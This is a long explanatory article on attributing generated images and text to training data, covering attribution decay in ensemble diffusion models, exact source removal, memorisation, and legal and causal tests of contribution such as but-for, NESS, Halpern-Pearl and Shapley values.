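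The perceptual measures use neural networks to estimate how much two pictures differ in appearance or content. In the preprint, the trend was weak for two of these measures, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.14. The 2026 study appears to have settled this.

Dai and Gifford estimate from the trend in pixel distance that a model trained on 100 million images would have a typical radius of about 7, for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this is a change of about 1.6% in each value, which few people would notice. The estimate could easily be wrong, because the largest training set they measured is about 640 times the size of the smallest, and 100 million images is about 610 times the size of the largest.

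Dai and Gifford also tested removing a constant share of the training set, because a single image makes up 0.4% of 256 images but only 0.002% of 50,000. MIT reports that the decay persisted. So even an artist whose catalogue grew as fast as the training set would probably lose influence over individual pictures. The decay also appeared when the researchers fixed the number of passes through the data, and in models that take a text prompt or a category label.

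These trends are averages, and individual pictures vary considerably. In Kaptur, Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, discusses two examples from the study. A picture from a model trained on 1,336 artworks changed substantially when the works of Robert Campin, a fifteenth-century painter, were removed from the training data. A picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks stayed essentially the same without those of Thomas Jones. But Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reproduces a generated portrait that looks much the same whichever of 744 artists is removed. The preprint's 1,336 artworks are by 744 artists, so this portrait and the Campin example probably share a training set. The size of a training set is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular picture is attributable.

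### Does switching off components match retraining?

The preprint compares ablation, meaning switching off components, with retraining in two ways. In the first comparison, the sources were whole classes of handwritten digits or items of clothing. Dai and Gifford built ensembles of six components, and for each dataset they also trained one ordinary model on everything and ten with one class missing. Whether they used ablation or retraining, removing a class made the model generate members of that class less often, and by a similar amount. (Pullovers were an exception, becoming more common after retraining without them. This is probably because the classifier that counted them confused pullovers with shirts and dresses.)

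The second comparison used sets of 384 images and treated each image as a source. For each set, they trained one model on all the images and 384 more, each with a different image replaced by a black square. An ensemble and an ordinary model are different generators, so they compared ablation and retraining indirectly. For each generated picture, they listed the eight training images whose removal changed it most and the eight that most resembled it, and checked whether the two lists shared any image. For digits, the lists overlapped for 272 of 1,024 pictures with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

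This shows that both methods have a similar, modest relationship to resemblance. It doesn't show that they would identify the same images or that the changes are about the same size. Size matters more here because attribution decay is a claim about how small the changes become.

The 1,282 retrained models in the 2026 study provide better evidence because they show attribution decay in ordinary diffusion models, but only for small training sets. Testing every image requires one model per image plus one trained on all of them, so 1,282 models can cover about 1,280 images at most. According to Melcher, the models were trained on small sets of handwritten digits. For ordinary models trained on 50,000 or more images, the evidence still comes from ensembles.

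### Resemblance and removal

In small training sets, removing the image that most resembled a generated picture was usually one of the removals that changed the picture most. This became less true as the sets grew, and with thousands of training images, removing the closest match was not much more likely to have a large effect than removing an image picked at random. Melcher reports that, according to calculations in the 2026 study, the error rate of attribution by resemblance approaches 100% as training sets grow.

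A separate study, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), found that methods based only on visual similarity choose plausible-looking images but do relatively poorly when researchers remove those images from the training data. But attribution decay itself partly explains the extreme error rates. If every removal changes a generated picture imperceptibly, the "most influential" image has only the largest of thousands of tiny effects, and there is little reason to expect it to resemble the picture.

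In the preprint, an approximation also produces more plausible-looking results than the exact calculation. To save time, Dai and Gifford calculated how a picture responds to a slight change in each component's weight, then extrapolated to switching the component off completely. In the test with 384 digits, the eight images that this method ranked highest included at least one of the eight closest matches for 838 of the 1,024 pictures. The eight that exact ablation ranked highest did so for only 272.

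### What the removal leaves in place

Gifford told MIT that his and Dai's method is "the first exact method for doing large-scale deletion efficiently". It is exact in that the remaining components contain no trace of the removed source. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a removal is exact if the model then generates the same pictures as a model built in the same way without the source. Dai and Gifford's method doesn't meet this standard because, as Murata and colleagues point out, it leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining would.

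For example, suppose each component learns only the mean of its training data, and sources A to F are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The four components learn 2, 3.33, 5 and 5.67, so the full ensemble gives their average, 4. Removing the components trained on A leaves the last two, which average 5.33. But retraining all four components without A would give 4.42, and retraining a single model without A would give 4.6. Ablation exaggerates the effect of A because F is in both remaining components while B, C, D and E are each in only one, as if a second copy of F had replaced A.

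With 22 components the imbalance is milder. If all the codes were in use, about 91% of the other sources would still be in four to seven of the eleven remaining components. But every removal still switches off half the ensemble, which probably changes the output even if the source had no influence. A small radius is therefore fairly good evidence that no single source mattered much to that ensemble, while a large radius is weaker evidence that some source did. With only 50,000 sources, most codes are unused, so one could measure the effect of losing half the ensemble by switching off eleven components that match no source's code.

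A bigger problem is that parts of the system that stay in use may have trained on the removed source. Many image generators work on compressed images and use an autoencoder to compress and decompress them. Two of the preprint's four ensembles for photographs of faces and all of its ensembles for art use the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. That autoencoder trained on a vast number of images, which may include the ones that Dai and Gifford remove. A removed painting could therefore still affect the output through the autoencoder, which would make the output look less attributable than it is.

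For the other two face ensembles, Dai and Gifford trained their own small autoencoder on separate images. The ensembles for digits, clothing and small photographs don't use an autoencoder. Because the decay also appears without a shared autoencoder, the autoencoder is unlikely to be its main cause. But the preprint had no such control for the art ensembles, so its results for artists are less secure.

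Murata and colleagues built a generator that meets their stricter standard. They left an existing image model, SDXL, unchanged and trained a small add-on for each of nine sources (four invented artists and five invented characters). A fixed rule combines the add-ons according to how relevant each one is to the prompt. To remove a source, the program deletes that source's add-on and applies the same rule to the rest. They tested seven such rules, with 72 removals for each, and in every case the pictures were bit-for-bit identical to those of a model assembled separately without the source.

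They also tried choosing the add-ons with a selector trained on all the sources together. Removing a source from that version left its influence in the selector, so the results no longer matched those of a model built without that source. Even when the source was unrelated to the prompt, this mismatch was larger than the change that removing such a source caused under their own rules. A small shared part can therefore affect outputs more than the removal a researcher is trying to measure. Similarly, their guarantee doesn't cover the images used to train SDXL.

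An ordinary image generator trains all its parameters on all its data. No part of it can be switched off to remove the influence of particular training examples, so Dai and Gifford's results apply to it only by analogy. Gifford told MIT that companies would need to change their models before they could show that an output doesn't derive from a particular person's work.

### Why one source stops mattering

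Models trained on entirely different pictures can generate almost the same output. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes training two models on separate sets of 100,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, after removing near-duplicates. The two models generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise. If replacing all 100,000 photographs makes so little difference, removing one would probably make even less.

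*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) qualifies this finding. When two such models start from a picture with only a little noise, their results diverge, so the models produce similar overall face structure but different fine details. Models trained on 10,000 images or fewer diverge much more at every noise level. An artist's brushwork might be one of the details that depend on the particular training set, although these experiments used only photographs of faces. Faces are also unusually uniform, and a model may have far fewer images to learn from when it generates something rare.

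Melcher reports that Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay happens because training sets repeat the same visual features many times. If so, removing duplicates from a training set, which developers often do to reduce memorisation, could make the model's outputs more attributable.

This explanation also shows the limits of removing one source at a time. Murata and colleagues added near-duplicates of two of their invented characters as separate sources. A character disappeared from the picture only when they removed both versions. Removing one version raised the loss on the generated picture by less than half as much as removing both. Adding up the effects of single removals would therefore underestimate the joint effect, and a tiny effect from each source need not mean that none contributed. In their earlier work on GUDA, Murata and colleagues gave the same kind of interaction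 as a reason to measure an artistic style as a whole instead of adding up scores for its pictures.

Dai and Gifford did not test joint removals in the preprint, and their design is poorly suited to them. In the ensemble with four components, removing A and B together leaves only component 4, so D disappears as well. Removing A and F together leaves no components. In an ensemble of 22 components, removing two typical sources would leave only five or six. Artists as a whole clearly matter, as Dai acknowledged when he told Yavuz that a model trained without any artwork "wouldn't exist".

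### Memorised works

Removing a work from the training data should change outputs most when the model has memorised it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Eric Wallace, Vikash Sehwag and others prompted Stable Diffusion with captions from its training data. An earlier Gizmodo report describes one case where the model returned the original image with slight digital noise. Creative Bloq's *The great AI art debate just got even messier* puts the memorisation rate at 0.03%. Wallace told Vice that the numbers were an undercount because the team had counted only "exact" reproductions. Melcher gives a much lower rate for production models, about one near-copy in a million, but he is probably counting all generated pictures, while the 0.03% probably refers to the training images tested.

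These results show that single works can have recognisable effects on outputs, even in a model trained on a very large dataset. But the effect of a removal depends on what counts as the source. If a training set contains a hundred copies of a poster and a developer deletes one, the model can probably still reproduce the poster. Melcher criticises Dai and Gifford's method on these grounds, because it removes files while the work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. When Yavuz asked about David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*, Dai said that a model could still generate something similar if traces of the painting remained in the data.

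The same was true of text in Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment. When they deleted only exact copies, the retrained model could still complete many memorised passages, but when they deleted partial matches too, it could complete hardly any. When Murata and colleagues removed the only source for an invented character, the character disappeared from every picture. Attribution decay is therefore compatible with strong dependence on a work, provided the removal includes everything the model could have learned the work from.

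Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* says that even when an output looks exactly like an artist's work, removing that work from the training data will leave the output unchanged. The Campin example contradicts this. Dai and Gifford's largest training set has 162,770 images, far fewer than the billion or so that Melcher gives for production models. Larger training sets probably make a typical picture harder to attribute, but they also contain more works that could be memorised.

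According to MIT, it is an open question whether attribution decay also occurs in language models. An existing design, FlexOLMo, might make it possible to find out. Each data owner trains a separate part of the model, called an expert, and combines it with a shared public model. A router chooses which experts to use for each token. Murata and colleagues show that the basic design meets their conditions for exact removal, so deleting an expert would give the same model as never having added it. But FlexOLMo's developers further tuned their main model's router on text chosen to resemble each owner's data, so the router could still contain traces of an owner's data after that owner withdrew.

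## If no single work was necessary, did none of them matter?

Attribution decay suggests a simple argument about responsibility. A work caused an output only if the output would have been different without it. If a model is trained on enough data, removing any one work from that data leaves most outputs practically unchanged. So for most outputs, no single work was a cause, and no creator can claim credit.

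A model trained on no pictures couldn't paint a sunset, yet each photograph in its training set can seem unnecessary when considered alone. If the model would have painted the same sunset without a certain photograph, the photographer doesn't seem to have contributed anything necessary, and the same reasoning rules out every other photograph in turn. This looks like overdetermination, in which several causes were present and any one would have been enough.

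It takes only two near-duplicates to produce the problem. Suppose a training set contains two scans of the same poster, A and B, from different websites, and the model reproduces the poster if it trained on either. Let $v$ be 1 if the model reproduces the poster and 0 if it doesn't:

| Scans in the training set | $v$ |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Each scan has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but removing both takes $v$ from 1 to 0. Two scans of one poster share nearly all their information, so leaving out one removes very little. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains more generally that leaving out an example removes only the information unique to it.

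### Attempts to rescue the but-for test

The argument's first premise is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, discuss the test's best-known failure, in which two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the test, although courts generally treat both as causes.

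Some defenders of the test describe the outcome in more detail. If one fire alone would have left a different pattern of debris, both fires were necessary for the pattern that occurred. The same argument would make almost every training image necessary for a generated picture, because removing almost any of them changes a few pixels. Wright and Puppe object that a suitably chosen description can make anything a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury. Similarly, if removing a work slightly changes the shade in one corner of the poster, that doesn't show that the work contributed to the poster. The analyst has to decide which features of the output matter before testing what caused them.

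Another defence is to treat A and B as one unit, which does pass the test. But a group can pass without each member having contributed, since A, B and an unrelated photograph would also pass together.

### Wright's sufficient-set test

In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) built on earlier work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré to develop an alternative he called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) restates it as the claim that a condition is a cause if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the result but would not have been without that condition. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) described Wright's analysis as the most successful and influential recent work on causation.

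All the training data except scan B, together with the training procedure, the prompt and the noise, form a set that is sufficient to produce the poster. Without scan A, the set is no longer sufficient, so A is a cause under this test. B is a cause by the same reasoning. The teapot isn't, because any set that is sufficient with it is also sufficient without it.

The test also works when no copy is sufficient by itself. Suppose the model memorises the poster only if it trains on at least two copies, and the data contains three. Each copy is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, so each is a cause. Wright and Puppe give the same analysis of three votes for a proposal that needed only two.

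Wright and Puppe disagree about contributions of unequal size. Suppose one website supplied two of the three copies and another supplied the third. The first website was necessary for the result and would have been enough alone. Wright would still count the second website as a cause, because the first contributed "at least" one copy, and that copy plus the second website's makes the two needed. Puppe would not split the first website's contribution this way, so he would not count the second. If the units are files instead of websites, all three files are causes on both views, so the disagreement is partly about the choice of unit.

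A more basic problem is that Wright's test doesn't define "sufficient". *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) makes this objection and proposes a definition: a set of events is sufficient relative to a causal model if setting those events in the model makes the outcome occur. A causal model of a fire can draw on known laws of combustion, but no comparable law predicts what a neural network will learn from a given dataset, so the practical way to check whether A suffices without B is to train a model without B. Wright and Puppe present their test as an inquiry into what actually happened, not into hypothetical events, but here it requires the same retraining as the but-for test, and for many more combinations of data.

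The test can also include too much. If any thousand pictures of dogs would teach a model to draw a dog and the training set has a million, then under the test each of the million is a cause of every generated dog. Wright and Puppe would probably accept this, since they separate causation from responsibility and note that courts generally deny liability for trivial contributions on other grounds. But a list of a million causes does little to show which pictures mattered most.

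### Actual causes and the order of training

Halpern and Pearl, who are computer scientists, write causal models as equations. In the poster example, A and B equal 1 if the corresponding scan is in the training data, and the equation for the poster is $P=\max(A,B)$. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, count an event as an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

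- The event and the outcome both occurred.
- There is a way of setting other variables, possibly contrary to fact, under which removing the event removes the outcome. With the event in place, these settings must not prevent the outcome, even if only some of them apply or the variables linking the event to the outcome return to their actual values.
- No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

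To test scan A, we set $B=0$. Removing A then removes the poster, and putting A back restores it. Scan A is therefore an actual cause, and by the same test so is scan B.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows the analyst to hold other variables only at their actual values. Scan B was in the data, so the analyst can't set it to 0, and removing A alone then changes nothing. Under this definition the cause is the pair, and each scan is "part of a cause". This separates the poster from a case in which the model needs both scans:

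| Test | Scan A, if either scan suffices | Scan A, if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Cause |
| Wright's sufficient-set test | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern's modified definition | Part of a cause | Cause |

So far A and B have played identical roles, but the order of training can make a difference. Halpern discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. The bottle would have shattered even without her throw, but most people would say she broke it and Billy didn't. Halpern adds a variable for each rock, recording whether it hit. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is the cause.

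Something similar can happen in training if the model trains on A first and learns the poster so well that B, which comes later, barely changes the parameters. If the analyst holds B's small update fixed and removes A's, the model never learns the poster. Removing B's update while holding A's fixed changes almost nothing. By Halpern's modified definition, A is a cause and B is not, although each still has a leave-one-out effect of 0.

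TracIn makes a similar calculation, because it ignores how a change would have altered later updates. It therefore predicts the results of retraining poorly, but it may be better at identifying which scan this particular model learned the poster from. In practice the answer is often less clear, because a model may forget A before it reaches B or go through the data several times.

The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern describes a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started, and shows that adding a variable for "the match alone caused the fire" makes the lightning the only cause. He considers this reasonable because the choice of variables reflects what the analyst cares about. But in a dispute over a generated picture, each side could choose variables that favour its own case.

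### Dividing an effect with the Shapley value

None of these definitions measures how much each scan contributed. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by averaging a unit's effect over every combination of the other units. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, apply it to the owners of training data. If $v(S)$ is the behaviour of a model trained on the data of the owners in set $S$, the Shapley value of owner $i$ is

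$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\|S|=k-1}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ owners. Equivalently, the owners' data arrives in random order, and each owner's value is the average change when their data arrives. For scan A,

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big]=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=\tfrac12,$$

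and B also gets one half. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) proves a more general version. With $m$ interchangeable examples of something, where $m$ is at least 2, each has a leave-one-out value of 0 and a Shapley value of $1/m$ of the total. Each of a hundred copies of the poster would get a hundredth.

Each scan would also have a Shapley value of one half if the model needed both, because whichever was added second would get all the credit. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether the scans are substitutes or are both needed. Leave-one-out effects do show this, but they add up to 0 if the scans are substitutes and 2 if both are needed, although the total to be divided is 1.

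According to Wang and colleagues, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, including symmetry and efficiency. Symmetry means that two units get equal values if they have the same effect in every combination, regardless of any other differences between them. An artist's own scan of her poster and a pirate's copy of it therefore get one half each, unless the method also considers which came first. If the pirate uploads 99 copies, the artist's value falls to one hundredth when each file is a unit, but stays at one half when each person is. Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest, and leave for future work how to handle attempts to inflate a contribution.

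Efficiency means that the values add up to the whole effect, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, so none of it is assigned to the prompt, the training algorithm or any data outside the units. It also makes the values depend on the baseline $v(\varnothing)$, which for Wang and colleagues can be a model trained only on public-domain works. If that model can already produce the poster, there is no effect to divide. Wang and colleagues convert the values to shares, which they use to calculate royalties. When they prompted their models for content unrelated to any of the copyrighted sources, the shares came out nearly equal. We can't tell from a quarter share each whether the four sources together contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

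The calculation also requires a model for every combination of owners. For the four painters in one experiment, Wang and colleagues could fine-tune a pretrained model on each of the 16 combinations. For the 744 artists in Dai and Gifford's art dataset, there would be about $10^{224}$ combinations. Random sampling can approximate the average, but Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of owners who each supply enough data to affect the model noticeably.

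### Finding the group that mattered

A more direct response to overdetermination is to remove works in groups. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) calls the effect of removing a subset $T$ of the training data the leave-T-out effect. This effect is 1 for the two scans together. The right group is hard to find when nobody knows in advance which works are interchangeable. A training set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs and 21 trillion groups of three, and each would need its own retrained model.

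Most fast methods avoid this search by assuming that effects add up. *STRIDE* (2026), for example, defines influence for whole groups but estimates it as a sum over examples. Under this assumption, the most influential group of a given size consists of the examples with the largest individual effects. But duplicates all have individual effects of 0, so their ranking is arbitrary. Removing one copy at a time doesn't work either, because nothing changes until the last copy is gone.

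Resemblance can help identify which works to remove together, and it is more useful for this than for measuring influence. Liu and colleagues did roughly this when they deleted every partial match to a memorised passage. Selecting works by resemblance would miss a group whose members look different but have the same effect on the model.

Removing any large enough group will change the output, since removing all the data would. A group is informative only if it is minimal, meaning that removing just some of its members would leave the output unchanged. *AUDITA* (2026), which studies failures in systems of several AI agents, proves that in monotone models, where adding a condition never undoes the outcome, the minimal groups are exactly the causes under Halpern's modified definition. It also proves that a condition in such a model belongs to at least one minimal group if and only if it passes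 Wright's test.

The smallest group may therefore leave out real contributors. Suppose a generated scene needs the only picture of a certain character and either of two pictures of a castle. The smallest group whose removal changes the scene is the character's picture alone. But the two castle pictures also form a minimal group, and both pass Wright's test. The result may not fully apply to neural networks, because training isn't monotone. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding the proceedings of the European Parliament to the training data made a model less likely to generate a given medical abstract.

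### Liang and Lu's model of creative dependence

Two economists have proposed using the but-for test to define infringement, and have studied what would happen as training sets grow. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, released in February, say that an output infringes on a work only if the model could not have generated it without that work. They represent each work as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions and a generator as a function $g$, which turns a set of works $C$ into the set of everything that a model trained on them could generate. They assume that $g$ is a closure operator, which means that it has three properties:

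- Preservation: the generator can reproduce every work in $C$.
- Monotonicity: adding works never makes an output impossible.
- Idempotence: training on everything the generator can produce makes nothing new possible.

An output infringes on work $c$ if it is in $g(C)$ but not in $g(C\setminus\{c\})$. An output is permissible if it doesn't infringe on any work:

$$p_g(C)=\bigcap_{c\in C} g(C\setminus\{c\}).$$

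The main example is a generator that can produce any blend of existing works. If each work is a point, the possible blends are the convex hull of the points, which in one dimension is the interval from the lowest point to the highest. With works at 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10, the generator can produce anything from 0 to 10. Without the work at 0, it can produce only 1 to 10, and without the work at 10, only 0 to 9. Removing any other work changes nothing. Outputs from 1 to 9 are therefore permissible, because the generator can produce them whichever single work is removed, and they make up 80% of the original range.

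Even an exact copy of the work at 4 is permissible, because the generator could have produced it by blending the works at 1 and 9. Liang and Lu accept that an output can closely resemble a work without infringing under their criterion, which they intend as a supplement to existing copyright rules. They also prove that adding an infringing output to the training set always makes more outputs permissible. If someone publishes the output at 0.5 and the model trains on it, the permissible range grows to 0.5–9, which reduces the protection of the work at 0.

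Their main theorem concerns the share of possible outputs, by volume, that are permissible. As more works are drawn independently from one distribution, this share approaches 100% if four conditions hold. The distribution must be light-tailed, which roughly means that extreme works become rare quickly, and extreme works must be able to appear in every direction. The generator must be able to blend any two of its outputs, and must not be too sensitive to small shifts in the works.

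For the convex hull, the proof shows that new works eventually fall inside the range of the earlier ones or barely outside it. Removing any single work then shrinks the hull by at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$, so the permissible share is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^d$. As the training set grows, $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 and the share approaches 1.

This need not happen with heavy tails. Liang and Lu use the Pareto distribution, which often describes bestseller sales and other superstar outcomes. If its exponent is 2, there is a 25% chance that the most extreme work lies at least twice as far out as the next one, however many works there are. When it does, at least half of all possible outputs depend on that one work. Liang and Lu suggest that avant-garde art may be heavy-tailed, while genre fiction and commercial films may be light-tailed. The evidence they cite for heavy tails in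 creative fields is mostly about revenue, citations and attention, which measure success rather than how far a work lies from other works.

Even with light tails, dependence can fade slowly. If works follow an exponential distribution along a line, the most extreme work is essential for about 12% of possible outputs on average with a thousand works, 7% with a million and 4.5% with a billion. The problem is worse in many dimensions. If removing any work shrinks the hull by at most 1%, the bound guarantees that 99% of outputs are permissible in one dimension but only 0.004% in 1,000 dimensions, and pictures have far more pixels than that. We therefore can't use the theorem to confirm that any existing training set is large enough for dependence to disappear.

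A group of works can have a claim even when none of its members has one alone. Liang and Lu prove that any output that infringes on either of two sets of works also infringes on the combined set, which may have further infringing outputs as well. The two scans of the poster, for example, have a claim only together. Liang and Lu conjecture that the theorem still holds for groups of limited size, and leave open what happens when groups grow with the training set. Dai and Gifford find that attribution decay persists when they remove a constant share of the data. This is some evidence that growing groups can lose influence too, though it concerns how much pictures change, not whether a model could generate them.

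The model also leaves out probability. It treats each output as either possible or impossible, but a language model normally gives every sequence of words some chance, however small. Taken literally, the criterion would then never classify text as infringing, because no work is needed to make a passage possible. Applying it would require a threshold, and the answer could depend on the threshold chosen. The model also omits the prompt and the works that make an output less likely. It treats works as independent draws, so none derives from another. A fan's close copy of an original therefore removes the original's claim, even though the fan could not have made the copy without it.

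## What if the works in the training set influenced one another?

Liang and Lu's criterion, like leave-one-out retraining, removes an original from the training set but keeps the fan's copy. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to know what a model gained from training on a particular file. But an artist may want to know what the model would produce if the work had never existed. In that case the copy wouldn't exist either, and the work's adaptations, reviews and imitations would be missing or different, so retraining without the work doesn't answer the artist's question.

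### What deletion leaves behind

Exact methods have this limit too. When Murata and colleagues remove a source from their generator, every other source stays unchanged, including any that imitate the removed one.

Zhang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which authors cited ChatGPT's summary of a book as evidence that OpenAI had trained it on their books. As in the Harry Potter example, a model trained only on other pages about the book might produce a similar summary. The summary depends on the book's existence, but not necessarily on the training data containing a copy.

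*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of a developer who deletes every copyrighted image of Spider-Man and retrains the model from scratch. The new model might still generate something very like him from what it learned from the remaining data. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue might prevent this, but most of that material would exist even if Spider-Man had never been created.

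A model can even learn to reproduce a work from altered versions alone. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that their language models had almost certainly not trained on, including a social media post of roughly 1,000 characters, and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one test, where each token of the post had a 50% chance of being swapped for a random one, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to complete the post word for word. The post was never in the training data, so it has no leave-one-out effect, yet none of the corrupted versions could exist without it. Real adaptations are rarely so numerous or systematic, so the experiment doesn't show how common this is in practice.

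### A song and its adaptation

Suppose that song A, from 1920, has a distinctive motif, and that song B, from 1960, is an adaptation that keeps it. A music model trains on both, and for a certain prompt the probability that its output contains the motif is 0.30. After retraining without A the probability is 0.25, because the model can still learn the motif from B. If A had never existed, B's writer would probably have written something without the motif, and the probability would be 0.02. (All these numbers are invented.) The effect of having A in the training set is

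$$0.30-0.25=0.05,$$

while the effect of A's having existed is

$$0.30-0.02=0.28.$$

The second figure is more than five times the first because some of A's influence reaches the model through B. Both figures are correct, but for different questions. A has a direct effect through its own file in the training set, and an indirect, or mediated, effect through the song it led someone else to write.

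Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines these effects by changing the cause and the mediator separately. Here, that requires one more number, for a model trained on A together with whatever B's writer would have written without it:

| | B as written | B as it would have been without A |
|---|---|---|
| A in the training set | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A not in the training set | 0.25 | 0.02 |

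Deleting A lowers the probability by 0.05, and then replacing B lowers it by another 0.23. In the opposite order, replacing B lowers it by 0.10 and deleting A by 0.18. Both orders give a total of 0.28, but they divide it very differently between direct and mediated effects, because the two songs are partial substitutes, like the two scans of the poster. The order would not matter only if the effect of each change didn't depend on the other. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which in this example is $0.23-(-0.05)$.

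The effects of an original and its adaptation also overlap. If we credit A with 0.28 for having existed and B with 0.10 for being the song it is, the total is 0.38, but the probability to be explained is only 0.30. This counts twice the part of A's influence that passes through B.

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To measure this indirect effect, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken if they had been on the drug. Nobody can find out how much that is without giving them the drug, so in medicine this mixed case is hard to produce, while simply withholding the drug is easy. With training data, the mixed case is the easy one. A developer can delete the file containing A and keep B, which exists because of A, but nobody can produce the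 case in which A never existed.

Direct and mediated effects can also oppose each other. Pearl discusses a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis directly while reducing it indirectly, by preventing pregnancies, which raise the risk. Similarly, if A's publisher were known for suing, later songwriters might have avoided the motif, making it rarer in the training data than if A had never existed. Deleting A from the training data would then make the motif less likely in the model's output, but the motif might have been more likely if A had never existed.

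### What it takes to imagine a work away

To work out the 0.02, someone needs a graph of which works derive from which, and a model of what later creators would have made instead. Let $q$ be the probability that B's writer would have used the motif even if A had never existed. Suppose that the model's probability of using the motif is 0.25 if B contains it and 0.01 if neither song is there to teach it. In a world without A, the probability is then

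$$0.25\,q+0.01\,(1-q).$$

This equals 0.02 if $q$ is about 4%. If $q$ were 50%, it would be 0.13, and A's effect would be 0.17 instead of 0.28. If $q$ were 100%, A's effect would be only 0.05, the same as the effect of deleting A. We can measure the 0.25 and the 0.01 by retraining, but not $q$, which is a fact about songwriting in 1960.

Common sources make $q$ especially hard to estimate. Suppose A and B both took the motif from an old folk tune. B would then have contained it even without A, so $q$ is close to 100%. But the training recordings could be identical to those in the case where B adapted A, and so could every model trained on any subset of them. Retraining therefore can't distinguish an effect of 0.05 from one of 0.28. Doing so would take outside evidence, such as a letter or an interview in which B's writer says where the motif came from.

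Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves a closely related result about programs that collect their own training data as they learn. For example, a program might play two slot machines to find out which pays better. If we reduce the weight of one early result, we can either keep the later results fixed, which Rege calls replay, or let the altered program keep playing and collect new ones. Rege shows that two environments can give the same results in every possible replay but different results when the later data can change. The answers can even have opposite signs. For example, a disappointing result from the worse machine may look harmful in replay, but it may have helped by steering the program towards the better one.

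Replay and recollection agree, on average, when later data doesn't depend on what the program has learned. Rege also identifies cases in which they differ but the program's logs are enough to calculate the effect. The program must affect later data only through its choices, its rule for choosing must be known, and any sequence of events that the change makes possible must already have had some chance of happening. The songs meet none of these conditions very well. There is no known rule for how a songwriter responds to an earlier song, and the events of 1960 happened only once.

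Any graph of derivation will also have gaps. If B's writer learned A from a singer who never made a recording, the connection may leave no trace, and an analyst would treat B as independent of A and underestimate A's influence. The opposite mistake is to draw an arrow between two songs because they sound alike, when both derive from a common source.

A work outside the training set can also affect the output. If the developer had collected only B, a method that scores training examples would give A no score, because A would not be in the training set to remove. But the probability of the motif would be 0.25, compared with 0.02 if A had never existed, so A's existence would still account for 0.23 of it.

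Training one model on the output of another creates many such links. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a law article, describes how several generations of synthetic data can spread protected expression through later training sets while erasing the record of its origin. But the later creator here is a program, so its training can be rerun, unlike a songwriter's career. A developer who had kept the first model's data, code and prompts could retrain it without A, generate the synthetic data again and train the second model on the result. This would show how the second model would have differed without the part of A's influence that passed through the first model.

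### Cohen's clean room

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) uses a graph of which works derive from which to define a counterfactual that retraining can produce. The aim is to keep people who use a generative model in good faith from accidentally copying a protected work. The name comes from clean-room design, in which a company tells engineers what a rival's product does but never shows them the product, so any resemblance in their version is the result of independent work.

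In the copyright dependency graph, an arrow from work $c$ to work $w$ means that $w$ "stems from" $c$ in a way that matters for copyright. Every work also stems from itself. For a dataset $D$ and a set of arrows $E$, Cohen defines a function that deletes everything stemming from $c$:

$$\mathrm{scrub}(D,c)=\{\,w\in D:(c,w)\notin E\,\}.$$

The clean room for $c$ is a setting in which a person uses a model trained on $\mathrm{scrub}(D,c)$ instead of $D$. For song A, the model is trained without A or B.

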